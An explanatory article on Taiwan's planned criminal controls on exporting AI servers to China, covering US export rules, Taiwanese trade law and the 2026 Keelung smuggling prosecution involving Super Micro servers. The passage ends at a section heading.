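# Taiwan's plan to make unauthorized AI server exports to China a crime: the smuggling cases behind it and its effects on server makers

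## AI servers, US export controls and Taiwan's place in the supply chain

Taiwan is the main manufacturing base for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and many of the companies that build computers around them are Taiwanese. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful of these processors to China. Taiwan has had no similar general rule. On 16 October 2026 its economy minister said that advanced AI chips and servers would join the island's list of controlled exports, so that prosecutors could treat an unauthorised shipment to China as a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, the Taiwanese law on export permits. Tom's Hardware reported the plan under the headline *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Weighs Tougher AI Chip Export Controls on China* (2026) more cautiously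 described the restrictions as under consideration, and that was still accurate on 6 December. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was then "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, and gave no details of the expansion.

### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known ones come from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, and descend from the graphics processors (GPUs) used for video games. An AI server is a computer that houses several of these chips with memory, networking and cooling, sold as one machine. Nvidia's B300, which figures in the Taiwanese prosecutions, is a chip, though press reports often use its name for the whole server. A typical B300 server holds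 eight of these chips, with links fast enough that software can use them almost as one large processor, and ordinary processors that feed them data. US law lists chips and the computers that contain them separately, and the cases in Taiwan concern whole computers.

Nvidia designs the B300 but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and packages the finished chips with stacks of memory. A contract manufacturer then mounts the chips on boards and builds the server to another company's order. The main contract manufacturers are Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese. A server brand such as Super Micro, Asus or Gigabyte sells the machine, either directly or through a distributor, and the buyer installs it in a data centre. However, the largest cloud companies order directly from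 contract manufacturers, and Super Micro, an American brand, runs its own plant in Taiwan.

Each sale adds another firm between Nvidia and the place where the server will run, which Nvidia tries to track. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) summarises a document from the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office that describes a strict review of every high-end server sale and a visit by company staff to any client that wants more than eight. These checks depend on the staff who carry them out and on clients being truthful.

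Fabrication, packaging and much of the assembly happen in Taiwan. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) described the island as home to "the vast majority of the world's AI chip manufacturing" and to many of the companies that assemble Nvidia processors into servers. Taiwan's percentage of server assembly is harder to estimate because it depends on whether one counts by company or by location. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron also build servers in Mexico and the United States, so Taiwanese companies account for a larger share of assembly than factories in Taiwan do. Factory location matters more for an export law because a Taiwanese permit applies to goods that leave Taiwan, whoever owns the plant.

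Chips and components for information and communications products make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, according to *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒. Most of these goods have nothing to do with AI, so a crate of electronics bound for China probably looks ordinary to a customs officer.

### How the US controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers American export rules. On 7 October 2022 it released the first controls on advanced computing chips for China, which it revised a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls work by measurement. BIS gives each chip a score, its total processing performance (TPP):

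TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H200, from the generation before the B300's, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip is in the controlled category if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and it packs that performance into a small enough area of silicon.

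In 2023, BIS replaced a test of connection speed with the measure of density. The 2022 rule had covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, and Nvidia responded by making models for China with slower connections and nearly the same computing power.

A chip that scores above the threshold needs an export licence but is not formally banned. Whether BIS grants the licence depends on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Newspapers usually mean this policy when they call a chip banned. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS weighs each application against set conditions.

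Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever in the world it takes delivery. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, for example, needs one just as its parent does. As Wise, Leonard and Young explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this requirement dates from November 2023, but many exporters came to doubt it after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, had absorbed part of the older requirement.

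### Why American law reaches a server built in Taiwan

US export controls apply to a B300 server even if it travels from a Taiwanese factory to its buyer without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The legal text, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, combines a test of the product with a test of its destination.

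To meet the product test, a foreign-made item must be on the control list as an advanced chip or as a computer that contains one. It must also either be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment, even testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment throughout, so a B300 meets the test regardless of Nvidia's own design work.

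The November 2024 version covered goods bound for a long list of countries, including China, and goods bound for any country if the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended the scope to all destinations. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

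Not every server covered by US export rules needs a licence. A seller can normally ship a B300 server from Taiwan to a German car maker without one, even though US law applies to the sale. To send the same server to a company in Shenzhen, or to that company's branch in Germany, the seller must first apply to the US government for a licence.

### What may go to China at the end of 2026

US policy on particular chips has changed direction more than once. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it. About three months later, the Trump administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounted in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could ship the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

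The rule that put this into effect, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), dates from 15 January 2026. It moves a chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read and write its own memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit with that chip in mind. Under the rule's conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, the exporter must certify that the exports will not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

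The rule's most important limit for Taiwan is that it relaxes controls only on "exports from the United States". Anything shipped to China from a third country, including the H200, still faces a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so for one to reach China lawfully, it must first go to the United States, where its importer pays a 25% tariff and the laboratory tests it. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to China with H200s inside is hardly more likely to get a US licence than one with B300s.

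| Product | US policy on sales to China | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Presumption of denial; memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s is over the limit | Taiwanese prosecutors describe the B300 as banned from sale to China |
| AMD MI350 series | Presumption of denial, for the same reason | Closed in practice |
| Nvidia H200 | Case by case from the United States; presumption of denial from elsewhere | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
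| Nvidia H20 | Same as H200 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| AMD MI325X | Same as H200 | Eligible for a licence; open only to approved buyers |

US approval to sell AI chips to China has not always led to deliveries. A House of Representatives committee published records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described H200 deliveries as negligible. On a call on 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, but did not give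 a reason.

Beijing's own policy is part of the explanation. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price, so either most of the stock does not appear in that quarter's revenue or the estimate is too high. Either way, Chinese companies that want the newest chips have no realistic licensed source, and the licensed supply of older ones has stalled.

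### Diversion, transshipment and end user

In a hypothetical case, a server brand in Taipei sells ten B300 servers to a hosting company in Penang, Malaysia. The order form lists the hosting company's own data centre as the installation site. The servers arrive in Penang, stay in a warehouse for four days, then go by air to Hong Kong and end up in Shenzhen, where a chatbot developer switches them on.

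The developer in Shenzhen is the end user, the organisation that finally uses the goods. The hosting company only bought and resold them. Sending them through Penang and Hong Kong is transshipment, which means shipping goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared, and it happened here because the goods went to Shenzhen instead of the destination on the order form. Transshipment is common, and it is legal if the seller declares the true destination and holds any licence required. Diversion can happen without a third country, for example when a crate flies directly from Taipei to Shenzhen under a false description.

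False papers protect the server brand as well as the person who writes them. Whether a seller has broken US export law often depends on what it knew, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A plausible order form from Penang lets a brand believe the sale is lawful. It also lets a brand with suspicions claim afterwards that it believed this, and investigators then have to show otherwise.

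### How a sale can break US law and be no crime in Taiwan

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its powers from a US law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A seller in Taipei who ships B300 servers to Shenzhen without a US licence has broken US regulations and may face US penalties, but Taiwanese prosecutors can bring charges only if the shipment is also a crime under Taiwanese law.

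In June 2026, exporting AI servers to China without authorization was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn a seller that a shipment might violate US rules, the Taipei Times reported, but they could go to court only if they found a breach of another local law. Taiwan had added the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC to a company blacklist in June 2025, and supplying those two required permission, but most Chinese buyers were not on the list.

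Prosecutors usually charged smugglers with falsifying documents instead. The charge is more effective than it might seem, because Nvidia and the server brands, wary of American penalties, will not knowingly release a B300 machine for China. A smuggler must therefore invent an acceptable customer, and Taiwanese law can punish the false documents this requires. But the charge covers only the false documents, not the export itself, so prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against an exporter who already had the servers and filled in every form truthfully.

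The announced plan would remove that dependence on false papers. Chuang reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) that the economic ministry intends to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two sides concluded in February 2026. An unlicensed shipment could then be an offence in both Taiwan and the United States.

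### Main events, May to December 2026

- May: Taiwanese authorities make their first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers, on charges of falsifying documents.
- 31 May: BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate.
- 10 June: The Taipei Times reports that Taiwan is considering controls on AI chip sales to all customers in China.
- 24 August: Prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, charge nine people over servers sent to China.
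- 16 October: Taiwan's economy minister announces that AI chips and servers will join the list of controlled exports.
- 4 November: Chuang reports the ministry's plan to follow the US foreign direct product rule.
- 17 November: Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China.
- 19 November: A new US rule on remote access and on exports to five more countries takes effect.
- 3 December: US senators question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling; the exchanges are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).
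- 4 December: Nvidia says it is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan for compliance with US rules.
- 6 December: Taiwan's economic ministry describes the expansion of export controls as under review.

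## What Taiwanese law covered before October 2026, and what the government announced

Whether an unlicensed export is a crime in Taiwan depends on which goods need a permit and which destinations count as restricted. The Foreign Trade Act leaves both to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which sets them by public notice. As far as its notices show, China was a restricted destination before October 2026 only for a dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment. Someone who sent an AI server there without permission therefore risked at most an administrative penalty, unless the paperwork was false.

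### Crimes and administrative offences

In Taiwanese law, goods that need an export permit are called strategic high-tech commodities. Article 13 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2019, official English text) forbids anyone to export them without authorisation. Exporters must also truthfully declare the intended use and the end user, and may not change either without permission. These duties apply to every destination, but the penalty for exporting without a permit depends on where the goods go.

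| Conduct | Articles | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting strategic high-tech commodities to a restricted area without a permit | 27 | Crime: up to five years in prison, short-term detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or a fine on top of either |
| Sending goods to a restricted area, without permission, after Taiwan has issued import papers for them but before they arrive | 27 | Crime, same penalties |
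| Changing the declared use or end user of imported goods, without permission, so that they serve to make weapons such as nuclear arms or missiles | 27 | Crime, same penalties |
| Exporting strategic high-tech commodities anywhere else without a permit | 27-2 | Administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspension of trading for a month to a year, or loss of registration as a trader |
| Changing the use or end user of imported goods, without permission, for purposes other than weapons | 27-2 | Administrative, same penalties |
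| Obtaining or using a trade permit by false means | 17 and 28 | Warning, administrative fine in the same range, or suspension; loss of registration in serious cases |

The official English version of Article 27-2 omits a "not", so it appears to punish the same weapons-related change of use twice. The Chinese text of the 2019 amendment makes clear that the provision concerns changes of use unrelated to weapons.

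The top fine is NT$3 million for both crimes and administrative offences. A crime can also lead to prison, and prosecutors handling the case can search offices and ask a judge to detain suspects. If an employee commits the crime in the course of business, the court can fine the company too. Article 27-1 then requires the trade agency to suspend the trader's imports or exports for one month to one year, or to cancel its registration. For a server maker that ships every day, even a month's suspension could cost far more than NT$3 million. Under Article 31, however, it may still complete deals made before the suspension once the agency has verified them.

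### How most exports to China stopped being a crime

Until 2012, anyone who exported any strategic high-tech commodity from Taiwan to China without a permit could go to prison for up to five years. The government then decided to treat China as a non-restricted area, except for 12 types of equipment for processing semiconductor wafers, including etching machines, ion implanters and lithography equipment. Local firms had long asked for the change, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (Shih, 2012). Chang Chun-fu, then deputy head of the Bureau of Foreign Trade, said that rules stricter than those of other countries would be unfair to Taiwanese firms. Exporters to China still needed permits, and the list of controlled goods stayed the same.

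In 2012, Taiwan reduced its penalties to align with the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Since Washington began restricting AI chips in 2022, aligning with the United States has meant heavier penalties. The October 2026 plan would restore the pre-2012 penalty, but only for AI servers.

A ministry notice posted in April 2022, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區*, still contained the exception for 12 types of equipment. It lists Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria as restricted areas, but for mainland China the restriction applies only to the 12 types. All other strategic high-tech commodities sent there come under the rules for non-restricted areas. In September 2023 the trade agency gave the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) the same six names, with "some goods" beside mainland China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times, that Taiwan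 did not treat unauthorised AI chip exports to China as a crime, which suggests that the ministry had not changed the arrangement by then.

Taiwanese law therefore punished selling a chip-etching machine without a license more harshly than selling the most powerful chips.

### When an AI server needed a permit

Even an administrative penalty was possible only if the server counted as a strategic high-tech commodity. BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information* explains that Taiwan belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls but bases its control list on their guidelines, and that in 2009 it adopted the European Union's lists of military and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. The United States set its performance thresholds for AI chips outside these groups, so adopting the European lists did not bring those thresholds into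 Taiwanese law.

In November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items to the list in three categories, advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. AI servers were not among them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry published the draft for a 60-day preview. If it follows the same procedure for AI servers, a rule will become binding at least two months after the draft is published.

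Goods outside the list can still need a permit under a "catch-all" rule, in place since 2004, for products that might help to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The ministry's test is broader than that, because a product meets it if the deal shows any one of the warning signs in the notice posted in 2022. For example, the buyer may refuse to explain the end use or have almost no business background, the final consignee may be a freight forwarder, or the packaging or route may be odd for no good reason.

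Read literally, the test would cover many smuggled servers. For example, a newly founded company that orders several million dollars' worth of hardware for delivery to a forwarder's warehouse shows at least two of the signs. But if the server was bound for China, the exporter still faced only administrative penalties under Article 27-2, because China was not a restricted area for servers.

### Why prosecutors turned to false documents

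The Foreign Trade Act imposes only administrative penalties on traders who use false statements to get a permit. Falsifying documents is a crime under Taiwan's general criminal law, and prosecutors relied on that offence for the detentions in May 2026 and again in the Keelung case.

What prosecutors have to prove depends on the charge. In a document case, they mainly have to show that a particular document was false, such as a statement that a named company would install the servers in its own data centre. They need not show that the servers reached China, although their arrival there is strong evidence that the document was untrue. In a case under Article 27, the document would matter less, and prosecutors would have to show that the goods were controlled, that they were bound for a restricted area and that the exporter had no permit.

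A charge over false documents also tends to fall on whoever wrote or knowingly used them. A financier who paid for the servers but left the paperwork to others may be harder to prosecute, although prosecutors can try to show that the whole group planned the deception.

### The company blacklist

Taiwan's company blacklist, formally the entity management list for strategic high-tech commodities, names foreign companies and institutions that Taiwanese firms may supply only with permission. Being on the list is one of the warning signs under the catch-all rule, so even otherwise unrestricted products need a permit when the buyer is listed.

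Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the blacklist in June 2025. According to the Taipei Times, US officials had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and President William Lai's government then reached that conclusion itself. The accounting firm EY noted in *安永稅務焦點* (2026), its newsletter on trade and supply chains, that the government had been revising the blacklist and the lists of goods frequently. The ministry published another version on 9 June 2026.

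Being on the blacklist mainly brings more scrutiny. Officials process an ordinary permit application in three working days, according to a chart of the procedure, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024). If the buyer is on the blacklist or a watch list, or officials have other doubts about it, further checks can take 10 to 15 working days each. For example, the agency responsible for the product may assess whether the declared use fits it, and Taiwan's offices abroad may look into the buyer. The trade agency also collects opinions from American counterparts who help with the checks, so the US government already had a role in some Taiwanese permit decisions before the 2026 trade agreement.

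Smugglers can easily get around a list of names. A hosting company in Malaysia or a month-old trading firm in Tokyo is unlikely to be on it, and a smuggler whose company does get listed can register another. The penalties are also limited. On the wording of the notice posted in 2022, even an unlicensed sale of servers to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen would bring only administrative penalties, because servers are not among the 12 kinds of equipment. That would explain why Bloomberg wrote in June 2026 that the proposed controls would let Taiwan prosecute AI chip smuggling to China as a crime for the first time.

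### From the June report to the December review

In June 2026 Bloomberg's sources described an export control covering all customers in China, probably limited to AI chips above a certain processing power. On the evening of 9 June the ministry responded that it would keep strengthening management of strategic high-tech commodities and that Taiwan and the United States were still discussing controls on high-end chips, according to Newtalk新聞's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026). The ministry released an extended version of its blacklist with this response, according to TechNews's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026).

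Eight days later legislators pressed Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, about the Super Micro case. Kung told the legislature's economics committee that the ministry had begun to amend the relevant laws and would move quickly, but first had to consult the agencies responsible for national security, science and finance (TechNews 科技新報, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026). The finance ministry is involved because it runs the customs service, whose officers would have to recognise a controlled server at the port.

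In July, the legislature's Legal Bureau, a research office, found that the checks came too late, according to *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026) in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. The bureau proposed that the government set up a system for managing deals before they are concluded, to block transshipment through third places. A check on the buyer before the sale is more likely to reveal plans to resell the goods than a customs inspection, which covers only the shipment and its declared destination.

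Kung announced the plan to Bloomberg on 16 October but gave no starting date, as 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) pointed out. Tom's Hardware reported a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both for unauthorised exports to China. The fine is roughly NT$3 million, the maximum already in Article 27. The government was therefore proposing to apply an existing penalty to new goods without increasing it.

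To make unlicensed server exports to China a crime, as Kung described, the ministry must add servers to the control list and also make China a restricted area for AI chips and servers, in effect as a thirteenth category. If it only added servers to the list, an unlicensed shipment to Shenzhen would still fall under Article 27-2 and its administrative penalties, because the 2022 wording exempts all but 12 kinds of equipment from the restriction on China. Article 13 lets the ministry make both changes by notice. Kung's remark in June about amending laws may refer to these notices, or to changes in the Act itself that the government has not yet described.

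In November the planned scope seemed to grow. Chuang reported a plan to align with the US foreign direct product rule, a much larger undertaking than enforcing a control list at Taiwanese ports.

The ministry's statement of 6 December was more tentative than Kung's announcement. The ministry said it was still studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods, based on the trade agreement and the Foreign Trade Act, and discussing them with companies. Stan (2026), in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*, also reports that the ministry had held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses to follow Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check their customers. Both statements can be true if the government has decided to control AI servers but has not decided how. Neither shows that the new crime already exists.

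### The commitment to the United States

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of February 2026 mainly covers tariffs and investment. The United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan promised, among other things, direct investment in the American technology industry. In October, Kung linked the agreement to export controls, saying that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", according to Tom's Hardware. Kung's reason was that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the agreement.

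The wording is loose, because "some" measures allows for others that differ, and "correspond" could mean the same thresholds or only the same general purpose. Events since February also suggest that the agreement did not settle the details. Four months after it, one of Bloomberg's sources said that Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of the US approach but had not decided how far to go, and that senior officials on both sides had yet to approve a deal on the controls.

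The agreement also cannot make anyone a criminal in Taiwan by itself. Under Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Act, a trade agreement that requires a new or amended law takes effect only after the legislature has completed its procedures. If the ministry can implement the agreement by notice, it can rely on Article 13, which lists implementing international cooperation and agreements as one purpose of the controls. In either case, a Taiwanese court would apply the Taiwanese rule, and a defendant could not go to prison for a shipment made before that rule took effect.

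### What is in force, announced and undecided

| Matter | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for strategic high-tech commodities; prison for unlicensed exports to restricted areas | In force |
| China as a restricted area for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment | In the notice posted in 2022; no reported change |
| Blacklist that includes Huawei and SMIC; catch-all rule | In force |
| AI servers and advanced chips on the control list | Announced, no date |
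| Criminal liability for sending them to China without permission | Announced, no date |
| Alignment with the US foreign direct product rule | Planned, scope unclear |
| Performance threshold | Undecided in public; Bloomberg's source thought one likely |
| AMD products | No specific statement |
| Shipments to Hong Kong and Macau | No specific statement |
| Re-export from third countries | No specific statement |
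| Chips that already have a US licence for China | No specific statement |

The threshold Taiwan chooses would probably determine whether the controls cover AMD. A rule based on processing power applies to any chip that exceeds the limit, whoever designed it. If Taiwan adopted the American limit of 4,800 for total processing performance, AMD's MI325X would have more than four times that figure and Nvidia's H200 more than three times. AMD could avoid the controls only if Taiwan named particular products or set a much higher limit, and neither approach would match the American rules well. Older and weaker chips are harder to predict, because a threshold slightly above or below the American one would change which of them are covered.

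Hong Kong may matter more in practice. US export rules treat it like mainland China, but Taiwan's notice refers to the "mainland area", and the Taiwan High Court described Hong Kong as outside the restricted areas. If the ministry copied the existing wording, an unlicensed sale to a data centre in Hong Kong would bring an administrative fine, while the same sale to neighbouring Shenzhen could bring a prison sentence.

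### One server, three routes

A dealer in Taipei could sell a B300 server to a Shenzhen company that is not on Taiwan's blacklist in three ways. The dealer could ship it directly, with Shenzhen on every form, or sell it through a trading firm in Tokyo or one in Jakarta. In those two cases, the papers would name the trading firm as the end user, and the firm would then send the server on to Shenzhen. All three sales break US law unless the seller has an American licence.

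An important question under Taiwanese law is whether a shipment to Tokyo can count as an export to China. The High Court answered a similar question about Iran in January 2025. In December 2018, GigaIPC, a subsidiary of the server brand Gigabyte, tried to ship industrial panel computers to a customer in the Iranian city of Isfahan. A customs officer found that the computers were on Taiwan's list of sensitive goods for Iran and needed a permit. A sales manager then had them returned to the company, changed the consignee to a logistics firm in Hong Kong and exported them on new papers. In a group chat, the manager explained that sending them straight from customs to Hong Kong and on to Iran would leave a record.

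GigaIPC's lawyers argued that an export "to" a restricted area requires the goods to arrive there, and that nobody had proved the computers reached Iran. The court disagreed, reasoning that the Chinese verb in Article 27 describes a direction and that customs officers have to decide before the goods leave Taiwan. It upheld the company's conviction because the manager knew the true destination and because GigaIPC had no staff training or internal checks that might have stopped the shipment. The court also rejected an argument that letting the ministry decide which goods and places Article 27 covers makes the article too vague. The ministry would use the same power to restrict AI servers.

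| Route | Old law | Listing that criminalises only exports to China | Rule that also reaches re-export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to Shenzhen, true papers | No crime; administrative penalty if the catch-all rule applies | Crime by the dealer | Crime by the dealer |
| Through Tokyo, false end user | Possible document offence | Crime by the dealer if the dealer knew about Shenzhen | Resale from Tokyo without permission is also an offence |
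| Through Jakarta, false end user | Possible document offence | Crime by the dealer if the dealer knew about Shenzhen | Resale from Jakarta without permission is also an offence |

Under the old law, a dealer in Taiwan who could obtain the server without lying to the supplier was safest exporting it honestly, even though this broke the American rules most openly.

A listing that covers only exports to China would also apply to some servers shipped through other countries. After the GigaIPC ruling, a dealer who knows that a server is going to Shenzhen cannot avoid liability by declaring Tokyo as the destination, and prosecutors need not trace the server to its final destination. They would, however, have difficulty proving that the dealer knew. GigaIPC's manager had discussed the plan in writing, but a more careful dealer might not. If the Tokyo firm deceived the dealer, or decided to sell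 to Shenzhen only after the server had arrived, the dealer has committed no crime under Article 27, and the Tokyo firm has exported nothing from Taiwan.

Only a rule on re-export would cover that firm. The Foreign Trade Act currently offers little basis for one, because its penalties for an unauthorised change of end user apply to goods imported into Taiwan, not goods that have left. The legislature would probably have to amend the Act to create a rule modelled on the American one. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, since Taiwanese police cannot search an office in Tokyo. Taiwan could put the firm on its blacklist, but that would stop later orders only until the owners set up a new company.

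Once AI servers are on the control list, a dealer would normally need an export permit to ship them to either Tokyo or Jakarta. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require the dealer to submit an end-use assurance from the buyer or the importing country's government, and to keep the records for five years. Prosecutors could then compare a signed statement with what happened later. But the regulations also contain an exception for the United States and Japan, so Taiwanese officials could see less of the Tokyo route. The English wording is awkward, but the exception seems to waive the permit for exporters with an approved internal compliance programme, as long as the buyer is not on the blacklist. If so, a large server maker with such a programme could ship B300 servers to a trading firm in Tokyo without applying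 for a permit, unless the ministry excludes AI servers from the waiver.

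## The Keelung prosecution: how Super Micro servers left Taiwan for China

On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro sales managers, over a single order of 130 B300 servers. Prosecutors allege that a group of dealers sent some of the servers straight to China and others through Japan or Indonesia. They say 74 reached Chinese buyers and the authorities stopped the other 56. Because unlicensed server exports to China were not a crime, the charges concern forged documents and the duties that employees owe to their employers.

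### The first detentions, May 2026

The case became public on 21 May, when the prosecutors' office announced that it was investigating three men. It accused them of conspiring to buy Super Micro servers in Taiwan and smuggle them to China using false documents for the export declarations, Newsday reported. The Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the investigation Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

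Prosecutors questioned the men overnight, then asked the Keelung District Court to hold them incommunicado, which cuts suspects off from almost everyone except their lawyers. The court agreed the same day. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, the court saw reason to suspect forgery and other crimes, and a risk that the men would flee, tamper with evidence or collude with witnesses. The order was not a finding of guilt. Taiwanese law allows at most four months of detention before charges, so prosecutors had until late September to charge the three or release them.

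Investigators seem to have found the scheme by luck. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026) traces the case to a drug investigation. 海巡署偵防分署's *115年第2季刑事案件偵查不公開檢討情形* (2026), a quarterly review by the coast guard's investigation branch, lists the branch's 21 May announcement, whose title includes a mahjong phrase for winning on a bonus tile. The Taipei Times (2026), however, credits customs officials, who noticed irregularities in a shipment bound for Japan and stopped it. Both accounts can be true, since a drug inquiry could have led to the smugglers while customs officers held the goods. A coast guard photograph in the Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* shows the servers in a Keelung warehouse on 20 May.

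In May, prosecutors spoke of smuggling to Hong Kong and possibly mainland China. At the start of July, they suspected the three men of "at least one" completed delivery, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). By late August, they had traced at least four deliveries.

### The searches of 29 June

In the second stage of the investigation, investigators turned to the companies that had handled the order. On 29 June they searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei and the offices of two listed Taiwanese companies, Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom, 王 (2026) reported for the Central News Agency in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*. Albatron distributes Super Micro's servers, and Chief Telecom runs data centres and rents out space in them. Investigators also searched the homes of six people, according to Constantin (2026)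 in *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens*.

Four of the six worked for Super Micro, one for Albatron and one for Chief Telecom. Prosecutors questioned all six and asked the court to detain three. Overnight from 30 June to 1 July, the court ordered the detention of two Super Micro managers, surnamed Lin and Wang, and an Albatron executive. The Next Web's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026) describes the executive as a vice president. The Albatron defendant in August was its chief executive, surnamed Lu, who is probably the same man. The other two Super Micro employees went free on bail but could not leave Taiwan. Neither appears among the defendants in August.

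Albatron confirmed the search and the detention in stock exchange filings. Chief Telecom said that it was cooperating and that its operations were normal.

In an open letter to customers on 1 July, Super Micro said the authorities had confirmed it was "not a target of this investigation". It said it had been helping them for several months and had given them access to employees' devices and systems. The company also disputed press reports that called the search of its offices a raid, and Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026) carried its denial the next day.

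The disagreement is mostly about the word "raid". The Central News Agency's Chinese-language report uses the ordinary legal term for a search, and in the parts of its letter that Bloomberg quoted, Super Micro does not deny that investigators came to the office and collected evidence. A search can be legally compulsory even if the company cooperates. Super Micro presumably disliked "raid" because it suggests that the company itself was under suspicion. In August, prosecutors charged two of its employees but not the company, which supports Super Micro on this point but does not settle whether it should have noticed the scheme earlier.

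Super Micro put all four employees on administrative leave. By August it was calling the two defendants "former employees".

### The Nvidia manager

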